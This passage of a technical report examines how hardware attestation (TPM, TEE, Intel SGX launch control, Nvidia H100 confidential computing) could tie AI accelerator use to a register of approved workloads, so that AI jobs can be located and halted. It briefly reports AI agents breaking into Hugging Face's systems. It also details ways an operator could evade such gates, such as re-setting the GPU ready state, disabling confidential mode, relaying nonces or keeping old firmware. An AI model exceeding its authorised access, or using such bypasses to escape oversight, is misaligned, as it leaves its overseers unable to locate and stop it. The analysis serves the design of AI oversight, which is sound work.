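# Hardware attestation as a way to tie AI accelerator use to registered workloads

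## How a machine proves what it is running, and what registration adds

Remote attestation lets one computer give another evidence of its identity and of the software it has loaded. A chip signs a short report on its own firmware and software with a secret key, and a service elsewhere checks the report before anyone hands over data, a decryption key or access to a network. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from an internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the examples of a bank that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state and a health service that refuses to send it patient records. Many recent processors can produce such reports, and so can some AI accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that train and run AI models. A government, a company or a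 cloud provider could use these reports to enforce a workload register, a list of the AI jobs allowed to run, so that unlisted jobs fail to start. The people responsible for stopping an AI system would then know where it runs.

At present they may not. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI reported that all workloads of the main model family involved had been shut down by 23 July. It then found one more low-traffic version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had missed that version while searching its own computers with its full attention on the problem. In the same month, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to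 halt them. But nobody can send a stop command to a copy they don't know about. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and are doing nothing more. That drill also requires a list of the agents that are running.

AI agents often lack a clear owner too. The security company Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over twelve weeks and found that about 76% of the enabled ones had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 (Help Net Security, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, 2026). Some agents run only monthly or quarterly, and the figures come from a vendor, so the share that people have abandoned is probably lower. Arrakis's chief executive says that nobody removes idle agents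 because in most companies nobody owns them, which is plausible. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, claim more broadly that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems have access to or who is responsible when those systems cause harm.

### Hashes, signatures and a key inside the chip

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. A hash can therefore identify a program of many gigabytes. A measurement is a recorded hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, which the machine computes as that piece loads. It identifies the file but does not show what the file does, so somebody has to inspect the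 file beforehand, approve it and publish its hash as a reference value. Every later check is only as reliable as that inspection.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. If the private key sits inside a chip and cannot leave it, a valid signature on a report means that chip produced the report. In the factory, some manufacturers burn a secret into fuses, microscopic links that an electric current permanently alters, while others have the chip generate its own key pair and release only the public key. The manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model. The manufacturer's signing key may have its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that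 the checking service already holds.

The fused key and the start-up code in the chip's read-only memory form the root of trust, and no lower layer checks them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the attestation key, or the factory process that installs it, can therefore forge evidence.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads a small program, the bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel, which starts everything else. Two techniques use this order, and people often confuse them.

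Under secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next before handing over control, and start-up halts if the signature is missing or wrong. This needs no network or outside service. The protection depends on who controls the list of accepted keys. On many ordinary servers, the owner can change that list or switch the check off.

Under measured boot, each stage measures the next by hashing it, stores the hash where the next stage cannot alter it, and then runs that stage whatever the hash is. The hashing has to come first because code that is already running could tamper with its own record. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. The kernel could go on to measure an application, adding a third set of claims to the evidence.

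That last step is optional, but for AI work it matters most. A standard Linux kernel with a valid signature passes secure boot, produces an ordinary record under measured boot, and then runs any program the administrator starts. The record can show an AI job only if measurement extends to the container image (a program bundled with the libraries it needs). Preferably, measurement also covers the model's weights, the learned numbers that distinguish one model from another.

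### The TPM and the TEE

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, usually a separate chip on the main board, that keeps keys and a record of measurements. Its measurement registers have an unusual property: software can add to them but cannot set them to a value of its choosing. To record a measurement *m*, the TPM replaces the register's old value with a hash of the old value and *m* joined together:

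new value = H(old value ‖ *m*)

After a restart the register holds zeros. If the machine then loads a bootloader with hash *b* and a kernel with hash *k*, the register ends at H(H(0 ‖ *b*) ‖ *k*), and later additions cannot in practice return it to an earlier value. On request the TPM signs the register's contents. It can also seal a key so that the key is released only while the registers hold specified values. A TPM cannot inspect the machine itself. Birkholz and colleagues stress that other components have to supply the values, so the attester is the TPM together with those components. If the first component in the chain supplies a false hash, the TPM will sign a false record.

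A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the running program as well as the record. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose contents the machine's administrator cannot read or alter by software. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* says that TEEs encrypt data before writing them to memory and decrypt them only when the computation needs them, and that the protection holds even if the operating system underneath is compromised. Intel's SGX protects a section of a single program. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, which suits AI software better because few people want to rewrite it. The processor measures what goes into the TEE at launch and signs that measurement, so the checker can ignore most of the software on the host. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range of protection, from ordinary process isolation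 up to specialised hardware that defends against people who open the chip or glitch its power supply. One vendor's description of such hardware as tamper-proof, which RAND repeats, is therefore too strong as a general statement.

### One attestation, step by step

The IETF architecture defines three roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier is the service that checks the evidence, and the relying party is whoever acts on the verifier's answer. For example, when a server in a data centre asks a key service run by a model's owner for the key to decrypt the model, the server is the attester and the key service is the relying party.

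1. The server requests the key. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, and the key service passes it to the server.
2. The server's attesting hardware collects its measurements, adds the nonce and signs the whole with the chip's private key. The signed bundle is the evidence.
3. The key service forwards the evidence to the verifier, which follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root certificate and looks for any that the manufacturer has revoked.
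4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurements with its reference values. The rule may require an exact match, membership of an approved set, or a value within a range.
5. The verifier issues an attestation result under its own signature. This can be a bare yes or no, or a longer list of findings, and it may have an expiry time.
6. The key service applies its own policy to the result and either sends the key or doesn't.

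Birkholz and colleagues call this route the background-check model, after an employer who sends a candidate's details to an agency. In their passport model, the device first gets the result from the verifier, keeps it, and shows it to any relying party that asks. The device can then work for some hours without contacting the verifier, but the result may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

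The nonce solves only part of that problem. It shows that the chip signed the evidence after the verifier sent the challenge, which rules out replaying old evidence, but it does not show when the measurements were taken. A server that started in March can validly sign its March measurements in October while running quite different software on top. Even if the measurements are fresh, the machine's state can change just after signing. Relying parties can shorten this gap by repeating the exchange, but they cannot eliminate it.

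An operator with two servers, one compliant and one not, could also forward the nonce from the non-compliant server to the compliant one and send back the compliant server's evidence. To prevent this, the protected environment usually generates a new key pair and includes the public key in the signed evidence. The key service encrypts its secret to that public key, so only the environment with the private key can decrypt it.

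An eight-GPU server is harder to attest because it is a collection of devices. The main processor and each GPU run their own firmware, and Nvidia's GPUs have a certificate chain separate from the processor's. Birkholz and colleagues call this kind of machine a composite device. Their example is a large network router in which every slot produces evidence about itself, and a lead slot collects the evidence and sends it to the verifier. Similarly, the AI server has at least nine parts to appraise (one processor and eight GPUs), and a verifier that appraises only the processor gets very little evidence about the GPUs, where the AI work happens.

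Finally, the verifier may be unreachable. In the IETF architecture, the relying party assumes a device is not compliant by default, so it denies access if the verifier doesn't respond. That is a nuisance for a single laptop, but if a register covered a whole country's data centres, an outage at the verifier would delay every job due to start. The verifier's operators would come under heavy pressure to let jobs run unchecked until the service came back. Results that stay valid for longer ease that pressure, but they also give a machine more time to drift from the state it attested.

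### What an entry in the register names

A machine can pass all of these checks and still lack permission to run a given job. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before admitting them to its network. The company wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer. Attestation provides evidence of a machine's health, and registration adds permission to run the job, tied to a person.

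A registered workload is a job with an entry that records at least its owner (ideally a person who can stop the job at any hour), the approved software, the limits on the job, such as the number of GPUs or the outside services it may reach, and an expiry date. The expiry date deals with the idle agents in Arrakis Security's figures, because permission lapses unless somebody renews it. Existing identity schemes cover parts of this. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe SPIFFE, an open standard that gives a cryptographic identity to a workload rather than to a person, and the "agent card", a file that lists an agent's capabilities and login requirements for other agents to read. As they describe it, the card helps other agents decide whether to delegate work to this one, but it was not made for someone who needs to find the agent and turn it off.

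In IETF terms, the verifier and the relying party each use part of the registration entry to make a decision. The verifier uses the hash of the approved software as a reference value. The owner, limits and expiry date belong in the relying party's policy, since no chip can measure them.

Proposals for registers can define "workload" quite differently, and the choice matters a lot. An entry may name a machine, a software image, a model or a task.

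| The entry names | What attestation can compare | What gets past the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | The chip's public key | Any job at all on that machine |
| A software image | The hash of the container or virtual machine image | Any model and any instructions the software accepts |
| A model | The hash of the weights, if the loading software measures them | Any use of the model, good or bad |
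| A task | Nothing directly | Anything the declared limits fail to block |

The software image is the natural unit for attestation, because loading an image is the event that the hardware can record. But the programs that serve AI models are general-purpose, and one approved image will load whatever weights it finds on the disk, so registering the image alone leaves the choice of model open. Registering the model as well solves this, but the hash of its weights changes with further training, or when the same weights are saved in a more compact number format. The verifier then can't tell from the hashes that two copies of what everyone would call the same model are related.

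Tasks are harder to verify because an agent's instructions usually arrive as text after everything has loaded, and there is no approved hash for "book the flights and do nothing else". The owner can declare a task, and the approved software can restrict which tools the agent uses, but the attestation then covers the restricting software and not the task. A register of tasks therefore records owners' promises and software that may enforce them.

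Even a perfect registry entry made in advance records only what may run. Someone trying to stop a system needs to know which jobs started, and on which machines. Matching the log of successful attestations to registry entries provides this information, and repeating the attestations often enough shows which jobs are still running. The log is itself sensitive. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation messages reveal a great deal about a device, including whether it runs a weak version of its firmware, which an attacker would want to know.

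### Reports and gates

If a server sends evidence that matches no registry entry, the verifier can report "not registered", but the job on the server keeps running unless something withholds a resource the job needs. The point where that happens is a gate, and gates fall into two groups according to what they withhold.

Some gates withhold a secret. In one of the use cases in Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer wants to keep its machine-learning model hidden from attackers, possibly including its own customers, so it releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a protected environment that has passed attestation. The same kind of gate can protect confidential data such as health records, payroll or the messages of an AI service's users. These gates are fairly easy to build because the secret's owner runs them on its own computers, out of reach of whoever operates the server.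 However, they bind only jobs that need the secret, and they act only at the moment of release. Once a key is in a server's memory, refusing the next request does not stop the job that already has it.

Other gates withhold the chip's computing power. The closest thing in the IETF document is a watchdog, a timer in a protected part of the machine that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. It is meant to rescue devices from malicious software that blocks updates and holds the machine to ransom. Chip licences would apply the same mechanism to AI accelerators, which would stop or slow down without a signed permission. This type of gate can end a job that is already running, and it applies even to jobs that need nothing from anyone else. It is also much harder to get right, because it may have to hold against the machine's owner, who has administrator rights,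 physical possession and plenty of time, whereas the watchdog protects the owner from an intruder.

### The unregistered job

Schemes that otherwise have little in common can be compared by whether they would allow an unregistered job to run in the following case. An operator has administrator rights over a server with eight GPUs, a common size for a single AI machine. They download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to copy. They add a harness, the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools, then give the resulting agent a task and start it without anyone having entered the job in a register.

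An operator who runs an unregistered job may mean no harm. They may have forgotten the form, or be trying something out over a weekend. They also don't attack the hardware by opening chips, stealing keys or altering firmware. Filing a false entry, or running the agent under a colleague's entry, is a different problem, and a scheme that stops plain unregistered jobs could still fail to stop it.

The job runs on an ordinary server that has every technique above switched on but no gate. Secure boot passes because the operating system has a valid signature. Measured boot and the TPM accurately record that operating system, and perhaps the agent's software, for any verifier that sends a challenge. If the operator puts the agent inside a TEE, the job still runs, and the data centre's staff can no longer inspect it.

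A gate on secrets would not stop the agent from running, because the weights are public and there is no key to withhold. The operator could not reach customer data or company accounts behind the gate, which would make the agent useless for many businesses, but the agent could still act on whatever else it could reach. To prevent it from running at all, the GPU itself, or something the GPU cannot work without, has to block it.

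## Intel SGX, which once ran only enclaves Intel had approved

In 2015 Intel began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects part of a single program, called an enclave. These processors blocked enclaves that Intel had not approved, but they did not restrict other software in this way. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, gives the example of a cloud service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts and analyses the images goes inside the enclave, and the code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside. An enclave runs with the lowest privileges on the machine and cannot operate the machine's devices directly, so it depends on the operating system for every file and network message.

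### How the processor turned an enclave away

An enclave has two identities: its measurement, and a hash of the public key of whoever signed it, which stays the same from release to release. In the first version of SGX, launch control used both:

1. The developer signs the finished enclave with a private key. The signature covers the measurement that the enclave ought to have.
2. On the user's machine, the operating system copies the enclave into protected memory page by page, and the processor hashes it on the way in.
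3. A special enclave from Intel, the Launch Enclave, checks that the signer is on Intel's list. If so, it issues a launch token containing the enclave's measurement, its signer's identity and the privileges it may have. The Launch Enclave authenticates the token with a key that the processor derives from secrets in its own fuses, so a token from one machine is useless on another.
4. The operating system calls EINIT, the instruction that makes an enclave ready to run. If the token is missing or wrong, EINIT returns an error and the enclave never starts.

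The Launch Enclave cannot approve itself, so EINIT also accepts any enclave signed with one key, even without a token. Intel held the private key and fixed the hash of the public key in the processor, so the same key controlled approval on every SGX machine. The approval list was a file that Intel's software checked, so Intel could change its policy without changing the chip.

Intel's list contained approved signers rather than approved programs. According to a 2018 Intel white paper, a developer signs a licence agreement, signs an enclave that is usually an empty dummy, and sends Intel the resulting signature file with a form. Once Intel adds the signer to the list, that signer's later enclaves can start too. Intel did ask applicants what they were building, but the processor could not enforce their answers. Costan and Devadas describe an enclave that contains only a generic loader, which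 fetches an encrypted program over the internet and runs it inside the enclave. Intel could approve the loader's signer without knowing what the loader would fetch.

Removing a signer was harder than adding one. According to the white paper, Intel's software tried to download the current list each time the machine restarted, and if that failed it used the copy that came with the application. A machine that stayed offline could therefore go on accepting a signer Intel had dropped. Similarly, Linux kernel developer Andy Lutomirski notes in *SGX notes from KS/LPC* (2017) that the hardware cannot check whether a token is fresh, so it accepts old ones even after the policy has changed. Launch control also applied only when an enclave started. The machine's own operating system could halt a running enclave at any time, but EINIT gave Intel no way to do so.

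### What Intel wanted from developers

Intel described the list as a security measure on its licensing pages. It said that the ability to launch an enclave puts a developer "in a position of trust" on someone else's computer, so it assessed whether applicants deserved that trust. Applicants had to follow secure programming practices, fix vulnerabilities within a set time, and promise not to write malware or spyware. They also had to protect their signing keys with special hardware and physical measures such as guards, cameras and background checks. In a licensing FAQ, Intel (2016) called the list a "control point" and said the licence let users of licensed products make certain assumptions about the software they relied on.

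Privacy was another reason for the restriction. Some enclaves can obtain a permanent identifier for the processor, and a malicious one could use it to track a machine even after it changes owners. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) says that one purpose of the Launch Enclave was to prevent abuse of that identifier.

Developers without approval could still write and test enclaves in debug mode, which required no licence. But debug mode includes instructions for reading and changing an enclave's contents from outside, which removes the protection SGX was meant to provide. Finished enclaves would not launch until the developer had completed licensing, according to Intel's guide to build settings. Rejected applicants could send more evidence to their Intel contact and ask Intel to reconsider. The FAQ mentions no appeal to anyone else.

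None of this affected ordinary programs. When the kernel developer Pavel Machek asked whether an administrator could disable SGX and use the machine like any older one, Greg Wettstein (2016), who had been reviewing the technology, confirmed on the kernel mailing list that there was an on/off switch. A developer without a licence therefore lost only the protection of an enclave. That could still matter commercially. Licensed software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs needed SGX, because the film industry wanted its keys hidden from the person watching. A company that Intel refused would have had trouble selling a player.

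### The case against an approver

Costan and Devadas of MIT called launch control perhaps the most troubling finding of their security analysis. Intel's patents showed that it had at some point planned to use the Launch Enclave to make sure that every enclave's author had a business relationship with Intel. Because Intel had a near-monopoly on desktop and server processors, they argued, it could use this control to decide which software companies succeeded. They acknowledged that the patents probably described an early design and said they could make no claims about Intel's current plans.

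Costan and Devadas also make a technical argument, which is more relevant to a workload register. Only the operating system (or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines) can load an enclave, and it sees everything the Launch Enclave sees, so it can enforce any rule the Launch Enclave could. They conclude that the Launch Enclave is needed only for rules that do not benefit the computer's owner. On the privacy reason, they note that system software can restrict access to the identifier and already has other unique identifiers, such as the network card's address.

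The argument works well against Intel's stated reasons, but a rule that is "not beneficial to the owner" may still be a good one if it protects the owner's customers or neighbours. A compulsory register of AI jobs would be this kind of rule, since an owner who wanted to register every job could have their own operating system enforce this. The argument therefore doesn't show that a register is a bad idea, only that enforcing one against an unwilling owner takes a check the owner can't control, with the key held by someone other than the owner.

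### Linux refuses Intel's list

Intel needed the Linux kernel to support SGX because so many servers run Linux. Intel engineer Jarkko Sakkinen sent the first patches to the kernel mailing list on 25 April 2016. On a slide in *SGX Upstreaming Story*, Sakkinen (2019) summed up the problem with that attempt as "Only Intel blessed enclaves :(".

The objections came within two days. Lutomirski (2016) replied that the kernel should decide whether to launch an enclave, and proposed that it include an open-source Launch Enclave that would approve anything, with a setting to turn it off. Molnar (2016), a maintainer of the kernel's code for Intel-type processors, said he didn't think the patches could be merged until the hardware's owner could start their own enclaves without an outside party's signature. In the same thread, Wettstein suggested copying Secure Boot and letting the owner replace the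 root key through the machine's firmware settings.

In notes published in 2017, Lutomirski set out these complaints as requirements. Developers should be able to create, run and share enclaves, generally without paying a fee or signing a contract. Owners and administrators should be able to restrict which enclaves run on their own systems. Software should move easily between systems, so that a user of one Linux distribution need not trust another distribution's launch enclave just to run a browser. He recommended against supporting chips that recognised only Intel's key, though he could accept them if Intel supplied a signed enclave that let the kernel apply its own policy. He doubted that any maintainer would go through Intel's licensing process, and said he certainly would not.

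The Linux developers wanted administrators to have launch control, but they objected to an outside company holding the key and to the contract that came with it.

### Flexible launch control

Intel responded by replacing the fixed hash with a changeable one. In newer processors, four registers hold the hash of the key that EINIT trusts. At startup, the firmware can lock these registers or leave them writable, in which case the operating system can load the hash of any key. Intel called this flexible launch control, and said in its 2018 update that it let the platform's owner, rather than Intel, control which enclaves launch.

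The dates suggest that objections on the mailing list were only part of the reason for this change. Jarkko Sakkinen (2016) told Molnar about the coming registers on 6 May, nine days after Molnar's objection. That is too soon for a new chip feature, so Intel had probably planned it already. Intel's update also gives a commercial reason: large companies and service providers wanted to run their own attestation services. A reply on Anand's thread in Intel's support forum, however, says Intel dropped its list of approved enclaves mainly because the open-source community had never liked it. The kernel developers' influence is clearer in what Linux then did with the registers.

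According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux supports only the writable configuration, "in order to give full control to the kernel on launch control policy". The kernel uses that control to accept any signer. Before each launch, it writes the hash of the enclave's own signing key into the registers, so the signer always matches the trusted key when EINIT checks. Anand, a developer whose company had already gone through Intel's approval process, discovered this when an enclave he had signed with a random key started normally on Ubuntu. A forum reply confirmed that this was by design. The Fedora Project also says that Linux now has no restrictions on who can sign an enclave.

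SGX support took years to reach the Linux kernel. Phoronix's *After Years Of Work With 40+ Revisions* reported that the patches had been through more than 40 rounds of review when a maintainer submitted them for Linux 5.11. During the last of those rounds, Lutomirski (2020) wrote that "Upstream Linux wants nothing to do with Intel's developer licensing." The Linux driver still works only on processors with flexible launch control, and in 2025 Vladis Dronov of Red Hat proposed a clearer warning for users whose processors lack it.

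Intel still kept some control. According to the forum reply, developers needed a licence and a place on the list to run enclaves on older processors, and a licence to use Intel's original attestation service. For a while, an unlicensed enclave could therefore run on a newer machine, but its developer could not use that service to prove to others what was running.

The owner of the hardware may not be the person using it. Intel's *Register Your Production Enclave* lists the possible launch approvers as Intel or a third party that manages the hardware, such as a cloud provider, a data-centre host or a company. Someone who rents a server has no more control over the registers than they had over Intel's list, unless the provider gives it to them.

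### GeForce cards and cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, Nvidia tried to limit one kind of work without using a list. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many GeForce graphics cards, which Nvidia makes mainly for games, that gamers could not find them in shops. Nvidia designed the software for its new RTX 3060 card to look for signs of Ethereum mining, then the most popular kind of mining on graphics cards, and to cut the mining speed by about half when it found them. It soon put similar limits on other GeForce cards. Miners gradually found ways round the limit, and it lost its purpose in 2022 when Ethereum stopped using mining.

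The mining limit required no registration, so it applied even to people who would never have registered. Intel's list, by contrast, could not restrict programs outside enclaves. But the limit depended on mining looking different from gaming. A registered AI agent and an unregistered copy do the same arithmetic on the same weights, so a chip that monitors only their behaviour can't distinguish them. At best, it could detect that a language model is running, and somebody would still have to check whether that machine had permission.

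### The unregistered agent on an SGX machine

Suppose the eight-GPU server has an Intel processor with the original form of launch control, and Intel has not approved the operator. The operator can still run the agent as an ordinary program, with the GPUs working entirely outside SGX. EINIT never executes because the program doesn't create an enclave. Launch control would stop the operator only if they tried to run the agent's software in a production enclave.

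The enclave also starts with flexible launch control and standard Linux. A data centre wanting a stricter rule could lock the launch-control registers to its own key and approve only enclaves on its own list. It would then have to supply its own driver, because standard Linux does not support SGX with those registers locked. The agent would still run outside an enclave.

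## What Nvidia's data-centre GPUs sign and when they accept work

SGX protected software on the main processor, not on the GPUs, where an AI agent's model runs. Nvidia extended the protection to the GPU with Hopper, its generation of data-centre chips that includes the H100. In confidential-computing mode, an H100 encrypts its traffic with the processor, blocks the host machine from accessing its memory and signs a report on its own firmware. It also does no work until someone sets a switch that Nvidia calls the ready state. The switch seems to be the kind of control a workload register needs, because it withholds the GPU's computing power, but today whoever runs the job controls it.

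A GPU can enter this mode only when attached to a confidential virtual machine, which the processor's TEE protects from the host. According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, preferably its later form SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with memory. The design does not trust the host's administrator, its operating system or anyone who interferes with the connection between processor and GPU. The mode therefore protects the person running a job from everyone else, but a register may have to work even when that person tries to evade it.

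Nvidia has published only an outline of what happens inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver to log its exchanges with an H100, then compared the results with Nvidia's patents. It is still unclear, for example, which of the chip's security processors handles attestation, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are in the part of the system that users have to trust anyway.

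### From power-on to a signed report

The machine's administrator turns the mode on by changing a setting stored in a small memory chip on the GPU board. The change takes effect the next time the GPU resets.

An H100 has several small processors besides the cores that do the arithmetic, and they start one after another, beginning with the Foundation Security Processor. Code in this processor's read-only memory checks the signature on its firmware, and on boards with a separate security chip, that chip also checks the firmware. The Nvidia driver, running on the CPU, then copies the remaining firmware into ordinary system memory and sends the security processor the address of the first piece, along with that piece's hashes, public keys and signatures. The security processor copies the piece into the GPU, verifies its signature and lets it run. The piece then loads and checks the larger program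 that manages the GPU.

The firmware therefore passes through memory that an attacker could reach, which is safe only because the GPU checks the signatures itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and that the hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. This is secure boot, but the owner of an H100 can't add their own signing key, as the owners of many ordinary servers can.

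The driver and the GPU next agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it for different kinds of traffic. A firewall also blocks the host's usual access to the GPU, which in ordinary mode lets an administrator read and change its control registers and memory. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses with confidential mode on, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do.

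The GPU can now prove its identity with a unique device identity key, which Nvidia burns into the chip's fuses in the factory. Only one of the GPU's internal security processors can read this key. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and it uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A GPU that starts with different firmware therefore gets a different attestation key.

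A verifier, which may run inside the confidential virtual machine or on a server elsewhere, then checks the GPU as follows:

1. It collects five certificates. The ones for the attestation key and the device identity key come from the GPU. The other three, which belong to Nvidia's provisioning authority, the chip model and Nvidia's root, come with the driver.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
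3. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the report and checks the signature with the public half of the attestation key.
5. It reads the report's 64 measurement records, each of which holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.
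6. It uses those versions to fetch the matching reference manifests from Nvidia. These are signed lists of approved hashes, and the verifier checks their signatures too.
7. It compares every record with the manifests. One mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

A pass means that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware and driver match versions Nvidia released, though not necessarily recent ones. The verifier picks the manifest for the version in the report, so an old driver can pass unless Nvidia has revoked its manifest or the relying party demands a newer version. Only Nvidia supplies the reference values in the manifests, and few people could check them independently because much of the firmware is closed.

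### The job is missing from the GPU's report

Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can check Nvidia GPUs as well as Intel's own processors. Intel's documentation (2026) includes a sample result for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. For each GPU, the result lists the chip type, the driver and VBIOS versions, and the state of each certificate. It also records that debugging is off, secure boot is on and the nonce matches, but it has no entry for a model, container or program.

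Requesting another attestation report while the job is running would not fill this gap, because the 64 records describe the GPU's firmware and configuration regardless of what it is computing. The GPU shares session keys with the confidential virtual machine, so it can check that some of the commands it receives came from there and were not altered on the way. But it does not check whether the workload is registered, so a command from the virtual machine to load an unregistered model would pass.

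The processor therefore has to measure the workload. Its TEE measures the virtual machine's starting software at launch, and that software can then check the container image before running it. Red Hat describes how its container platform, OpenShift, uses the processor's and GPU's reports together. Software inside the virtual machine collects the processor's evidence as primary and the GPU's as additional. Red Hat's attestation service checks the processor's evidence itself and passes the GPU's to Nvidia. A policy then combines the results, and by default the service releases a secret, such as a key to decrypt the container image, only if both pass.

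By default, Red Hat's policy for the GPU needs no reference values from the customer, because Nvidia's service does all the comparing. The policy for the processor does need them, since only the customer knows which software it has approved. A workload register would also belong in the processor policy, with the hash of a registered virtual machine or container as one of the reference values. The GPU check would stay the same for every job.

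Neither report is much use to a register on its own. The processor's report could come from a machine with no GPU, and the GPU's report could accompany any job. An operator might also try to pair good reports from two different machines. The measured software in the virtual machine prevents this by setting up session keys with the attached GPU and checking that GPU's certificates. A verifier that recognises the software's hash can rely on it to have done both. Intel calls the joint check composite attestation, and warns that checking the GPU alone doesn't give a complete confidential-computing solution.

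Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request, which covers the eight-GPU server. It returns a result for each GPU and one overall pass or fail for the GPUs together. A joint check reports the processor's result separately, so a relying party has to read both to check the whole server. If Nvidia's attestation service is down during a joint check, Intel's service returns an error and no result, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Customers can run Nvidia's verifier locally instead, but it still needs manifests and revocation data from Nvidia.

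Even a joint attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so that it adds no delay to later requests, according to Nvidia's July 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The operators of a register would therefore have to require repeated checks to know which jobs were still running.

### Who sets the ready state

A GPU does not start accepting work automatically after a successful attestation. Nvidia says in the documentation for its attestation software that "the user or control plane must explicitly set the Ready state". The control plane is the management software that starts and stops machines. An administrator sets the state by running one command inside the confidential virtual machine. This step applies only in confidential-computing mode.

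The switch lets a customer check the GPU before sending it anything private, but doesn't force them to. The command includes no attestation result, and Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* lists it after the step that confirms the mode is on, with no attestation in between. Google's customers have to run the command after every reboot. If they take the GPU out of the ready state, they have to reboot the virtual machine before the GPU can be ready again.

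A data centre could build a registration gate from this. It would supply a virtual machine image in which only a small control program has administrator rights, and give users a container inside it. At start-up, the control program would attest the processor and the GPUs, look up the container's hash in the register, and set the ready state only if it found a current entry. When the entry expired, the program could withdraw the ready state, and the job's owner would have to reboot and pass the check again. This needs no new hardware. The gate would stop an employee who forgot to register a job, and a cloud provider could impose it on customers by offering no other image.

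Anyone who controls the host could get around the GPU's ready state. They could start a different virtual machine image, in which they have administrator rights, and type the command that sets the ready state themselves. Or they could turn off confidential-computing mode, which removes the ready state. The GPU needs only this command and has no equivalent of SGX's launch token to check. A central register could add a check to the software that sends the command, but the owner chooses that software.

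Nvidia's documentation lists confidential virtual machines, confidential containers and a newer arrangement called "bare metal", which uses dedicated machines without a virtual machine around the job. Bare metal is meant for AI laboratories that put their models on hardware they don't own. It keeps the hardware's owner out, but the laboratory's own host software and administrators remain trusted, so it gives no basis for enforcing a rule against the laboratory.

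Nvidia has more power over the GPU than anyone else, but it does not use that power to decide which jobs run. It could revoke a chip's certificate, and careful relying parties would then refuse to send that chip any secrets. The chip would still compute, because the ready state doesn't depend on the certificate. Nvidia also has some contractual control through its September 2026 terms, which require a paid licence for commercial use of confidential computing (development use is free) and let it audit customers' usage records. When a customer uses its attestation services, Nvidia may collect the IP address and the certificates that identify the GPU. It could use these to build a partial list of which GPUs have attested and from where, but the list would contain no information about their jobs.

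To make the ready state binding on owners, Nvidia would have to change the firmware so that the GPU accepted the command only with a signed permission. Owners could not remove that check by installing their own firmware, because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. They might keep an older version that lacks the check, unless the chip also refused old firmware. The permission would amount to an operating licence for the chip, and would raise the same objection that Linux developers made to Intel's list.

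The unregistered agent runs on an eight-GPU H100 server as Nvidia sells it today. If the operator leaves confidential-computing mode off, there is no ready state to set, and the downloaded model loads as usual. If they turn the mode on, their virtual machine passes attestation because all the firmware is genuine, and they can set the GPUs to ready and start the agent. The data centre's staff would then learn much less about the job from the host's memory and control registers. The agent fails to start only where somebody else controls the host and offers only images that include the workload register's check.

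### What is deployed in late 2026

A gate on the ready state can cover only machines that support the mode, and some descriptions understate how many do. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their server but could give only one to each confidential virtual machine, because their system did not yet support more. With driver version 570, Nvidia announced the general availability of Protected PCIe, a mode in which all eight GPUs in a Hopper server work together. In Blackwell B200 and B300 servers, up to eight GPUs can share the protection, with encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between them.

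| Generation | Hardware | GPUs that can work together in the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100 and H200 servers | One, or eight with Protected PCIe |
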